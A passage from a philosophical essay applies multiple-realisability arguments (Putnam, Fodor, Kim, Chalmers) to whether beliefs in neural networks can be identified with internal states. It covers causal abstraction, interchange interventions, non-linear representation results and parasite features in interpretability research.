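Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science except basic physics. Suppose economists have a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. On the traditional account, reducing the law to physics takes three further laws:

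S₁ ⇄ P₁  S₂ ⇄ P₂  P₁ → P₂

P₁ and P₂ are kinds that physicists recognise. The first two laws are "bridge laws", which match each economic kind with a physical one, and the third is an ordinary law of physics.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor thinks it would be an accident on a cosmic scale if that list named a kind that matters to physics. A description can be true of many physical events without appearing in any scientific law, such as Fodor's "is transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower".

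So Fodor accepts token identity and rejects type identity. He also saw that computers would strengthen his case. If automata can satisfy psychological descriptions, there are probably vast numbers of possible automata that do, made of practically anything, and no neurological term applies to them.

Polger and Shapiro think that Gresham's law is a poor example. Gold and silver coins wear down, and dishonest people shave metal off them, so some coins contain less metal than their face value requires. People spend those coins and save the others. The law therefore depends heavily on what the money is made of. This correction is fair, but it weakens Fodor's argument less than they suggest. The law applies because of the gap between a coin's face value and the value of its metal, and gold and silver coins can both have that gap.

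### Identities for one kind of creature

Lewis rejected the first premise. He held that pain is whichever state fills a certain role, and that this state can differ between species, just as the winning number can differ between lotteries. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, states the position more exactly. Whenever a system has a mental property M, it belongs to some physical structure type T and has some physical property P, and it is a law that systems of type T have M when and only when they have P. There could then be separate reductions of human pain and reptilian pain, which Kim calls local reductions.

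A species may be too broad a type, because people's brains differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical possibility, that the physical state realising a mental kind could change over time within a single creature. Kim replies that we can always choose a narrower type. If the types became so narrow that each covered hardly anyone, looking for the physical basis of pain might no longer be worthwhile, but each creature's pain would still depend on its physical state in a lawlike way.

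Neural networks suit this approach better than brains in one respect: thousands of computers can run a model with the same weights, whereas no two people have the same brain. "GPT-J with its published weights" is a narrow type with many members, and a discovery about one copy holds for the rest. The discovery need not hold for a copy after further training, let alone for a model trained from scratch. How far such findings generalise depends on whether separately trained networks tend to develop similar internal states.

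Block also objects that local identities leave out what all pains have in common that makes them pains. Kim answers that pains share a pattern of causes and effects. Creatures in pain need not have anything internal in common, but a functionalist who believes in multiple realisation is already committed to that.

### Jade

Another way to save the identity is to treat "the mammal state or the octopus state" as a single state that every hungry creature is in. Putnam dismisses this as ad hoc but does not explain why. Fodor objects that joining two kinds with "or" does not generally produce a kind that can figure in a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but he doubts that anyone would call it a law that "sunlight on green plants or friction" causes "carbohydrate synthesis or heat".

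Kim agrees that such disjunctions are unfit for laws, but argues that this counts against Fodor. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find that all are green, and then discover from the records that every piece was jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite, so "All jade is green" would not have the support that millions of favourable cases normally give a law. Jade is not a kind that lets one reason from observed samples to new ones.

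Suppose that pain occurs exactly when a creature is in the human state, the reptilian state or the Martian state. Kim argues that if this disjunction is too mixed to figure in laws, then so is pain. Psychologists might find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This would be true because of how human brains work, so it would give no reason to expect the same of Martians, whose brains work differently. Kim supports this argument with the principle that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it on that occasion. If those states have different powers, a general science of pain has no subject matter.

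This leaves two options, neither of which Kim is keen to promote. Either pain is a disjunctive property, or there is a concept of pain but no single property that corresponds to it. On the second option, people can still be in pain, just as there is plenty of jade even though there is no science of jade.

The comparison with jade works better for some generalisations than for others. If part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with wants to produce action, then every belief will do so, and evidence from people can be a guide to Martians. Similarly, Kim lists hardness among the features by which people decide what to call jade, so we would expect an untested piece of nephrite to be hard. Kim advises anyone who wants a psychology of all species to "be careful, above all, with your inductions", and this warning applies to everything that is not part of the defining role. What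 psychologists have learned about how people revise beliefs under pressure or cling to them does not automatically hold for a network, and a pattern that researchers have confirmed in a hundred transformers does not automatically hold for people.

### Which differences count

Other critics doubt that mammals and octopuses are an example of multiple realisation. Bechtel and Mundale argue in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded in 1999) that philosophers have compared brains in finer detail than minds. In broad terms, a person and an octopus are both hungry because both look for food. In finer detail, they differ in what they look for, how and when, so their hunger differs too. Someone who ignores these differences but counts every difference between the brains will find multiple realisation everywhere. Bechtel and Mundale expect mental states and brain states to match when both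 are compared at the same level of detail.

They add that a "brain state" in Putnam's sense is "something of a philosopher's fiction". Neuroscientists talk about activity in brain areas, which they distinguish partly by function, and they routinely compare species. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann studied 55 species for his 1909 map of the cortex and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers still use macaques to learn about human vision.

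How to do the matching is not obvious. The Brains Blog's *What is "the grain problem"?* observes that colour vision is clearly a finer category than vision, but that it is hard to say what the corresponding series would be for cells and their parts. Sungsu Kim, in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, objects that similarities between related species are the wrong evidence. Humans and macaques inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so we should expect the areas to correspond. A proper test would look at traits that evolved independently, so the octopus was a good choice.

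Artificial networks are a harder case for the proposal. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, point out that one could call part of a network its "prefrontal cortex" only by ignoring anatomy and going entirely by function. A brain state in that sense would be the kind of abstract state that Putnam and Fodor had in mind, which could occur in silicon as well as in neurons. An identity theorist who defined brain states this way would therefore be adopting Putnam and Fodor's view.

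The argument still needs a standard for when two realisations are different. *Functional Kinds in the Special Sciences* (2020) requires the realising states to belong to distinct kinds under some independent classification. Shapiro requires them to differ in ways that are causally relevant to the function they perform. By his test, a red corkscrew and a blue one are not two realisations of a corkscrew, because colour plays no part in removing the cork.

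Polger and Shapiro think that talk of computation has made people careless about multiple realisation. A computation can be "abstract" in two senses. A Turing machine, considered as a mathematical object, has an endless tape, which no physical object has. It is not identical to any physical thing because it is mathematical, not because computers are built in many different ways. A description of a real computer is abstract when it leaves out detail, but that alone does not make the thing described multiply realisable. If water is H2O, it does not become multiply realisable when someone describes it as the stuff that fills the oceans. So even if a model's belief is computational, one has to look at actual cases to find out whether it is multiply realised.

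Cao (2022), in *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism*, challenges the idea that systems made of very different materials would have the same functional states. A thing's function limits what it can be made of, and the more exactly one specifies the function, the fewer materials will do. Neurons do much more than fire or stay silent. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide affects neighbouring cells, and non-neuronal cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons. Speed matters too, because a response that arrives too late is a different response. A device that reproduced all these interactions might have to be made of much the same materials as a brain. Cao remains a functionalist and accepts that this conclusion is biologically chauvinistic.

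Cao's doubts are about the full range of mental states in a living animal. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and counts some neural networks as fairly successful alternative realisations of them. Belief could belong to either group. If its role includes every effect that tiredness or hunger has on what people believe, a language model does not come close to filling it. But astrocytes may matter only as a means to an end if the role is mostly to draw conclusions, answer questions and guide choices. This is the earlier choice between taking the role from science and taking it from common knowledge, and it determines whether the second premise is true of belief.

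### Chips, numbers and algorithms

The phrase "internal state" can refer to different levels of a neural network. It can mean the physical states of the chips, such as charges in memory cells, or the weights and activations, which are numbers. It can also mean the algorithm, which is the procedure the network carries out with those numbers, such as using a landmark's name to look up its city.

An activation is a number, and the same number can be stored in different physical states. An activation of 3 can be one pattern of charges in one manufacturer's chip and a different pattern in another's, and the pattern also depends on whether the computer uses 16 or 32 bits for each number. Since the same model can run on either machine, Putnam's argument works very well against identifying the model's belief with a physical state of a chip. But interpretability researchers propose identifying beliefs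 with activation patterns, or with something in the weights, and the variety of chips is no evidence against that.

Refuting type identity at a given level, such as that of activations or algorithms, requires two systems that share a belief but differ at that level. The third premise is therefore a new claim at each level and needs its own evidence. A belief could be multiply realised at one level but not at another.

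### One function, different activations

It is easy to make two networks with different activations and the same behaviour. Take a hidden unit, a unit between input and output, that multiplies its input by an incoming weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and passes the result on through an outgoing weight. Here are two such units:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 3 | 1 |
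| Outgoing weight | 2 | 6 |
| Activation for input 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output for input 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Activation for input 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Output for input 2 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 6 = 12 |

For negative inputs both give 0, so they compute the same function. The reason is that, for any positive number c,

max(0, c·w·x) = c · max(0, w·x)

where x is the input and w the incoming weight. One can multiply the incoming weight by c and divide the outgoing weight by c without changing any output. The MLPs in GPT-type models use a smoother function in place of the cut-off at zero, and for them this exchange is not exact.

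Reordering the units in a layer also changes the activations in those models without changing the output. Suppose a layer has unit A and a unit C with incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 4. For input 1, the activations are (3, 0) and the output is 6. Swapping the units, along with their weights, changes the activations to (0, 3), but the output is still 6. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. A probe trained on one version of the network could fail completely on another that behaves identically.

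This looks more like a change in units of measurement than multiple realisation. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that its temperature has two realisations. The same is true of the activations 3 and 1. Each matters only through the outgoing weight that multiplies it, and the product is 6 in both networks. A and B would have identical descriptions under a suitable convention, such as requiring every incoming weight to be 1 or −1. Swapping two of a network's units changes only the order in which they are listed. By Shapiro's test, these differences are no more relevant than a corkscrew's colour, at least while the weights stay fixed.

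They do matter if training continues. Suppose both networks receive the input 1, and training lowers the output by subtracting from each weight 0.01 times the rate at which the output rises with that weight. For A those rates are 2 and 3, so its weights become 2.98 and 1.97, and its output falls to about 5.87. For B the rates are 6 and 1, so its weights become 0.94 and 5.99, and its output falls to about 5.63. The networks no longer compute the same function. Anyone who, like Putnam, makes learning from experience part of the relevant organisation must count A and B as different from the start.

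For a model with fixed weights, the example counts against identifying a belief with a particular list of activations, as the rotation of the residual stream did. It is compatible with the better claim that a belief is something unchanged by rescaling and reordering, such as what a group of units contributes to the next layer. The example also counts against Bechtel and Mundale's expectation that a detailed enough study of the mental side will reveal a difference for every difference in the brain, because no study of what A and B do with fixed weights, however detailed, will tell them apart.

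### Different algorithms, the same belief

Networks can also reach the same answer by different procedures. One network might store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Another might store that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris, and combine the two when asked where the tower is. Both answer "Paris". But if someone changed the stored location of the Champ de Mars to Rome, only the second network would answer "Rome". No rescaling or reordering turns one procedure into the other. Yet people ordinarily say that someone who remembers where the tower is and someone who has to work it out from a map both believe it is in Paris.

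Putnam came to think that such variety also defeated his own theory, functionalism. Functionalism was itself a type identity theory, since it identified each type of mental state with a type of computational state, which is more abstract than a physical type. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that creatures with the same belief may differ in their programs as well as in their materials, and that there is no reason to expect all of them to share one computational state. The octopus argument therefore applies to computational states as well as to physical-chemical ones.

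The earlier replies can also be made at this level. One can restrict the identity to systems that run one kind of program, or accept a disjunction of programs, which raises Kim's question about jade. A functionalist can also define belief by a role that is not tied to any one machine table. Both networks above contain something that leads from questions about the tower to answers about Paris, and Lewis's platitudes do not specify how many steps this should take. Polger and Shapiro note that functionalists had mostly moved from machine tables to roles of this kind well before 1988. The change protects the theory but makes it harder to find beliefs inside a model, because the less a role specifies about the steps in between, the less it helps in deciding which of a network's states to look at.

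### Why looking inside can still help

Many philosophers and psychologists also concluded from the argument that people who study the mind can ignore the brain. If the mind is software, the details of one machine that runs it seem irrelevant. McGrath and Russin reply that this confuses two kinds of autonomy. They agree that multiple realisation supports *ontological* autonomy, the claim that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds at the level of implementation. But *methodological* autonomy, the claim that one can and must study the mind independently of what implements it, does not follow.

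Their example is chess. People play it with wooden pieces, on a screen, or with coconuts in the sand, so a piece does not need a certain shape to be a pawn. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy by examining the wood. But an observer who has to infer the rules by watching can learn from the pieces' appearance. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a strong hint that they all move in the same way. This hint is useful even though it would be missing from a game played with coconuts.

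Psychologists and people who study language models are both in the observer's position. McGrath and Russin use the point against two opposing views. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks might merely implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already described, in which case psychologists could ignore them. But by studying a network that implemented grammatical structure, researchers could still learn that the structure was different from what they had supposed, or that a learner could acquire it from examples. Bechtel and Mundale argued that because neuroscience has helped psychology, mental states are not multiply realised. This doesn't follow either, since studying the brain can teach us about the mind even if minds can exist without brains.

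So a researcher who finds a direction that distinguishes what a model treats as true from what it treats as false may have good evidence about the model's beliefs, whether or not any belief is identical to that direction. The strength of this evidence depends on the network. Chess sets are easy to read because their makers give pieces with the same function the same shape, but nobody does this for the units of a neural network. Training may produce units that are more like the coconuts, and researchers would then have to work out each unit's function from its behaviour, as they would work out a coconut's from how it moves.

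## What it takes for a network to be in a functional state

Putnam once remarked in passing that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description, and by 1988 he had developed this into an argument against functionalism. If a belief is a functional state, whether a network has it depends on which functional states the network is in. That depends on how one may match the network's numbers with the states of an abstract machine. If any matching is allowed, a rock is in every functional state that a network or a person can be in.

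### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The most permissive view is the simple mapping account. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes it as the view that a physical system implements a machine if some map pairs the system's states with the machine's states so that the system's state changes match the machine's. If the machine's rules lead from m₁ to m₂, a system in a state paired with m₁ must go into a state paired with m₂.

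Putnam argued, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, that every ordinary object meets this condition for every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine without inputs or outputs that simply alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. So one can give the range of states it passes through in each minute a name of its own, and pair the names with A and B:

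| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Paired with |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A |

Let *a* be the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and *b* the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. For seven minutes the rock alternates between *a* and *b*, as the machine alternates between A and B. To match a machine that went A, A, C, B, one would only have to fill in the last column differently. This method always works, because one chooses the pairing after the rock has gone through its states.

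In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 lecture, Searle (2002) made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so the wall is running WordStar. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule this out. He was more worried that people assign computational states to physical things rather than discover them there. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so it can't be made of just any material, whereas a computer is anything whose states somebody can treat as 0s and 1s. If he is right, and belief is a computational state, a model has beliefs only relative to someone's interpretation of it.

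### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only a *trace*, the sequence of states from a single run. To implement the machine, the rock would have to be such that *if* it were in *a*, however it got there, it would go into *b*. Had conditions around the rock been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that is not in the table. The machine may also have states C and D that it never enters on this run, and the table lists no rock states for them. A vending machine, by contrast, has a definite response to dimes even if nobody has ever given it one. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is an unnatural state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

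Chalmers then found that these demands are easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that runs through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. One can match every state of any machine without inputs, even the states it never enters, to combinations of clock and dial positions in a way that makes all the required "if" statements true. So an object with a clock and a dial would implement every such machine.

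Chalmers's solution was to require states with parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes his *combinatorial state automata*, in which a state is a list of values such as (1, 0, 1, 1). The physical system must have a separate part for each entry in the list, and these parts must affect one another as the machine's rules require. Twenty on–off entries give about a million states. A clock and a dial could supply a label for each state, but the labels don't have twenty parts that someone could change one at a time with the right effects on the others.

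Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened and makes the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a machine running its program. A trace is not enough for belief, because to say that a model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is partly to say how it would answer questions nobody has asked it, and a trace doesn't determine those answers. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories like Chalmers's still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. If he is right, ruling out rocks is not enough to give a network a single set of functional states.

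### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues define matching causal structure in a way that researchers can apply to networks. They describe both the network and the proposed algorithm as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Researchers intervene on a model by replacing a variable's rule, in the simplest case with a fixed value, and then running the model forward.

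Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One map, τ, translates the values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair is an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under interventions without settling where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. A *constructive abstraction* settles this by assigning each variable its own set of units in the network. The sets do not overlap, and some units may be left over.

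### The equality circuit

Geiger and colleagues take their example from a test of abstract thought in animals and children. The subject sees two pairs of items. The items in each pair are either the same or different, and the subject has to judge whether that relation is the same for both pairs. The correct answer is yes for two circles followed by two stars, and also for a circle with a star followed by a square with a cross. It is no for two circles followed by a star with a cross. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

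An obvious algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0.
- C is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

Now take a small network with inputs x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and a first hidden layer of four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first two inputs match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1 and the other 0. The units h₃ and h₄ treat the second pair in the same way. With p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, a second hidden layer and an output unit together compute

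y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

which is 0 when p and q are equal and 0.01 when they are not.

The mapping assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which counts as 1 when the two units are equal. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way, and y to C, which counts as 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

To test the mapping, run the network on a *base* input and on a *source* input. Then run it on the base input again, but with h₃ and h₄ copied from the source run. This is an interchange intervention:

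| Run | Input | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base, with h₃ and h₄ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The network answers no to both inputs when it runs undisturbed, but yes to the mixture. The algorithm predicts this answer if B₁ stays at 1 and B₂ changes from 0 to 1. The network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for every choice of base and source. A network that had only memorised the answers to all sixteen inputs would behave identically until someone intervened, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to match the algorithm's predictions after that.

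### Why the activations need rotating

That network was designed by hand. Geiger and colleagues report that when they trained a network on the task, no set of its units corresponded to B₁ or B₂. They found the structure only after rotating the space of a layer's activations.

A made-up case with two units shows why. Suppose training has mixed the two comparisons like this:

u = 0.8·B₁ − 0.6·B₂
v = 0.6·B₁ + 0.8·B₂

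In the base run B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so (u, v) is (0.8, 0.6). In the source run B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so (u, v) is (−0.6, 0.8). The aim is to change B₂ to 1 and leave B₁ alone. Copying v from the source gives (0.8, 0.8), which corresponds to B₁ = 1.12 and B₂ = 0.16, so B₂ has hardly moved. Copying u gives B₁ = −0.12 and B₂ = 0.84, which changes B₂ but wipes out B₁ as well. Neither unit carries either comparison. But one can undo the mixing:

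B₁ = 0.8u + 0.6v
B₂ = −0.6u + 0.8v

Replacing B₂ with 1 and converting back gives (0.2, 1.4), the same activations the network has when both pairs match.

Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one redescription like this a *translation*. They define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, drawn from a suitable class of translations. Whether a system implements an algorithm then depends almost entirely on which translations are suitable, which the definition does not specify.

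In practice, a computer finds the rotation. In *distributed alignment search*, it adjusts the rotation until interchange interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then test the rotation on held-out pairs of inputs. The proportion of outputs that match the algorithm's predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

### Any network, any algorithm

What happens if one allows every translation? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a theorem about this. They make five assumptions:

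1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output results from some setting of the activations.
4. The network has units in the right order to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

It follows that the network implements *every* algorithm for that task, provided that interventions use only values that some input could have produced.

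In outline, the proof uses the fact that no layer loses any information about the input. One can therefore define a map that recovers the input from the activations, computes any variable in the algorithm from that input, and puts the value in its own coordinate. When an experimenter changes that coordinate, the map, which is in effect an enormous lookup table, has to convert the result back into activations. Because every output can be reached from every layer, one can choose activations that lead the network to give the answer the algorithm would give.

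Geiger and colleagues recognise that this is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a paper about consciousness, replies to Putnam that an arbitrary pairing contains nothing lawful that corresponds to interventions on the machine. That is a good answer to the example of Putnam's rock, but the maps in the theorem do support interventions, on variables that can be changed separately. Requirements about causes, counterfactuals and parts therefore do not exclude them.

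Sutter and colleagues also looked for such maps in practice. They compared leaving the units as they are, rotating them, and passing them through a reversible neural network, which can bend the space as well as rotate it. On the equality task, they trained small networks with 16 units per layer, which answered over 99% of cases correctly. With the reversible network as the map, intervention accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. With rotations, it fell substantially in the third layer, which on its own could suggest that the trained network makes its comparisons early and then discards them. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an intervention accuracy of over 80%.

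The language-model experiment used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. The models came from the openly available Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet the bending maps reached an intervention accuracy of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size.

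An untrained model cannot identify who got the mango, but its activations preserve the words of the sentence, and a powerful enough map can do the remaining computation. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. One-layer and two-layer maps became perfect only later in training. Rotations improved roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and were nearly perfect only when it was fully trained. This suggests that training had put some of the algorithm's structure into the network.

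The failure most relevant to what follows was the map's low accuracy on test sentences with different names from those the researchers had used to fit it. The map had apparently learned about particular names rather than the order of names in general.

Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured by how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem guarantees. This reassurance is justified for one algorithm in these experiments, which copies the first item before doing anything else and stayed at around 50% under every kind of map, but not for the algorithms that compare pairs or record the order of names.

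### More than one algorithm for one network

The problem arises even when the maps are not enormous. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that a single algorithm can fit different parts of one network's activation space. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that a given detailed model can generally be aligned with a given abstract one in more than one way.

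Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which redefining a circuit's inner variables yields the equality circuit. The original circuit has inner variables D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D₂. Unlike the equality circuit, this circuit has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches. Now let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. If the first pair matches, the final answer is yes exactly when the second pair matches. If the first pair differs, the final answer is yes exactly when the second pair differs. In both cases, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, as in the equality circuit.

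The drawback is that interventions become strange. Setting B₁ to 1 requires setting D₁ to 1 and also replacing the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the last two inputs. Most people would say that the circuit does not really work this way. Geiger and colleagues agree that this intuition is strong, but they say it comes from what makes a good explanation rather than from what implementation is.

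Non-uniqueness is a serious problem for Lewis's account, on which a mental word names nothing if two candidates fill its role equally well. Suppose two different subspaces of a model's activations passed every test for being its belief about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers could not settle which one is the belief by running the same tests more carefully. They would need some other reason to prefer one way of mapping the belief onto the activations.

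### Linear maps

Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps. This is reasonable because a layer typically starts by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so a later part of the network can pick up a linearly encoded feature directly. The restriction therefore reflects how the network uses information. But it also rests on the empirical hypothesis that networks encode concepts linearly, and researchers who try only linear maps will not find the exceptions.

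Nor does linearity keep out everything spurious. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Let g be a model's record of a subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n be the coordinate that controls the verb, −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". In ordinary English g has no effect on n. Now describe the same activations with the coordinates

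z₁ = g  z₂ = n − g

A sentence about a man has g = −1 and n = −1, so z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0. If we replace z₁ with 1, its value from a sentence about a woman, and leave z₂ at 0, converting back gives g = 1 and n = 1. The model now favours "are", although both sentences had singular subjects, and an experimenter might conclude that it uses gender to choose the number of the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They produced this one in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had weaker and less consistent effects in their experiments, though they prove that rotations can also go wrong under stricter assumptions.

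A careful researcher might have believed the other case. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the map found a "carry" variable in it. Replacing the variable's value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind succeeded. But deleting the two dimensions that the map had picked out only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but it strongly suggests that the model was not using the variable to add.

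Researchers could make the same mistake about a belief. One direction might separate prompts about the Eiffel Tower from prompts about the Colosseum, and an unrelated direction might raise the probability of "Paris". A linear map could combine the two into something that researchers would mistake for the model's belief about the tower.

### Simple maps, and maps that work on new inputs

Another proposal is to allow any map but prefer simple ones, since simpler maps sufficed as training went on. But the theory doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, so it can't settle whether to prefer a rotation that reaches 85% or an eight-layer map that reaches 100%. Researchers faced the same problem with probes. They tried penalising memorisation, plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring how briefly a probe can be described, but they didn't reach agreement. Simplicity also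 depends on how it is measured. A rotation of a space with 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 adjustable numbers, while a formula that bends the space might have three.

A less arbitrary check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. Any accuracy the map reaches there is not due to learning by the network. This check would have shown at once that the 100% result did not depend on training. It might not detect parasite features, because a direction that controls verbs presumably arises only in training.

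Geiger and colleagues judge a map mainly by whether it helps predict generalisation. If a child passes the equality test with shapes and faces by using the equality circuit, the child should also pass with shapes and arrows, needing only to see whether two arrows point the same way. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating variables with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

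This restriction is the best justified of them, at least for belief. The role of a belief includes its effects on differently worded questions, on inferences and on plans. If a map identifies the belief for "The Eiffel Tower is in" but must be refitted for a question about restaurants near the tower, it does not identify a state with that role. The restriction therefore bears on which state a network is in, and not only on what makes a good explanation. It is unclear how different the new inputs must be, but held-out examples of the same type are too easy, since the parasite features passed on those.

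Geiger and colleagues add that one may also want to predict how a system will change with further training. A map that works perfectly while a model's weights are fixed could be useless once further training changes them.

### Maps tied to representation

Following Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", one could allow only interventions on states that represent something, which would exclude most lookup tables. This restriction is principled, but it may be circular. On the view that Geiger and colleagues find natural, h₃ and h₄ together represent the sameness of the second pair *because* they play the role of B₂ in the algorithm. One would then need the map to find out what the units represent, but could not decide whether the map is allowed without already knowing what they represent. Avoiding this circularity requires an account of content that does not depend only on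 a state's role inside the network, such as one based on what the state tracks in the world.

### How this limits claims about beliefs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and a minimal notion of implementation that puts no limit on the maps. They say that many true claims of implementation explain very little. This notion may be enough for an engineer who wants to control one network on a fixed set of inputs.

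Someone who says that a belief *is* a functional state, and that a network is in it, also needs to say which maps from the network's internal states to an algorithm's states are allowed. With no limit on the maps, the network is in the functional states of every algorithm that fits its behaviour, and "the belief is v" is true of far too many candidates for v. Identifying a belief with an internal state is therefore only as good as the limits on the map used to find it. For example, experiments could refute the claim that, when only rotations are allowed as maps, v plays the role of this belief in GPT-J on questions unlike those used to find v, and does not in an untrained copy. Without these qualifications, it is hard to say what would count against the claim.

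Searle might reply that this proves his point, since people choose the limits to suit their interests. This is partly true, because people who care about control will accept maps that people who care about prediction reject, and both may be right by their own standards. But their interests determine only which question they ask. The map for the mango sentences failed on unfamiliar names, and the model didn't need the carry variable to add, regardless of anyone's interests or choice of labels.

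## Whether content depends on what lies outside the network

The equality circuit has a variable that is 1 when its first two inputs match. The circuit would be the same whether the inputs stood for shapes, musical notes or playing cards. So even a flawless map from a network's activations to an algorithm does not settle what the algorithm's variables are about. According to externalism, that depends partly on things outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the example of a mosquito bite, which a mark on the skin can be only if a mosquito made it. A physically identical mark made by a surgeon would not be a bite. If beliefs are like bites in this respect, a network's weights and activations alone do not determine what it believes.

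### Twin Earth

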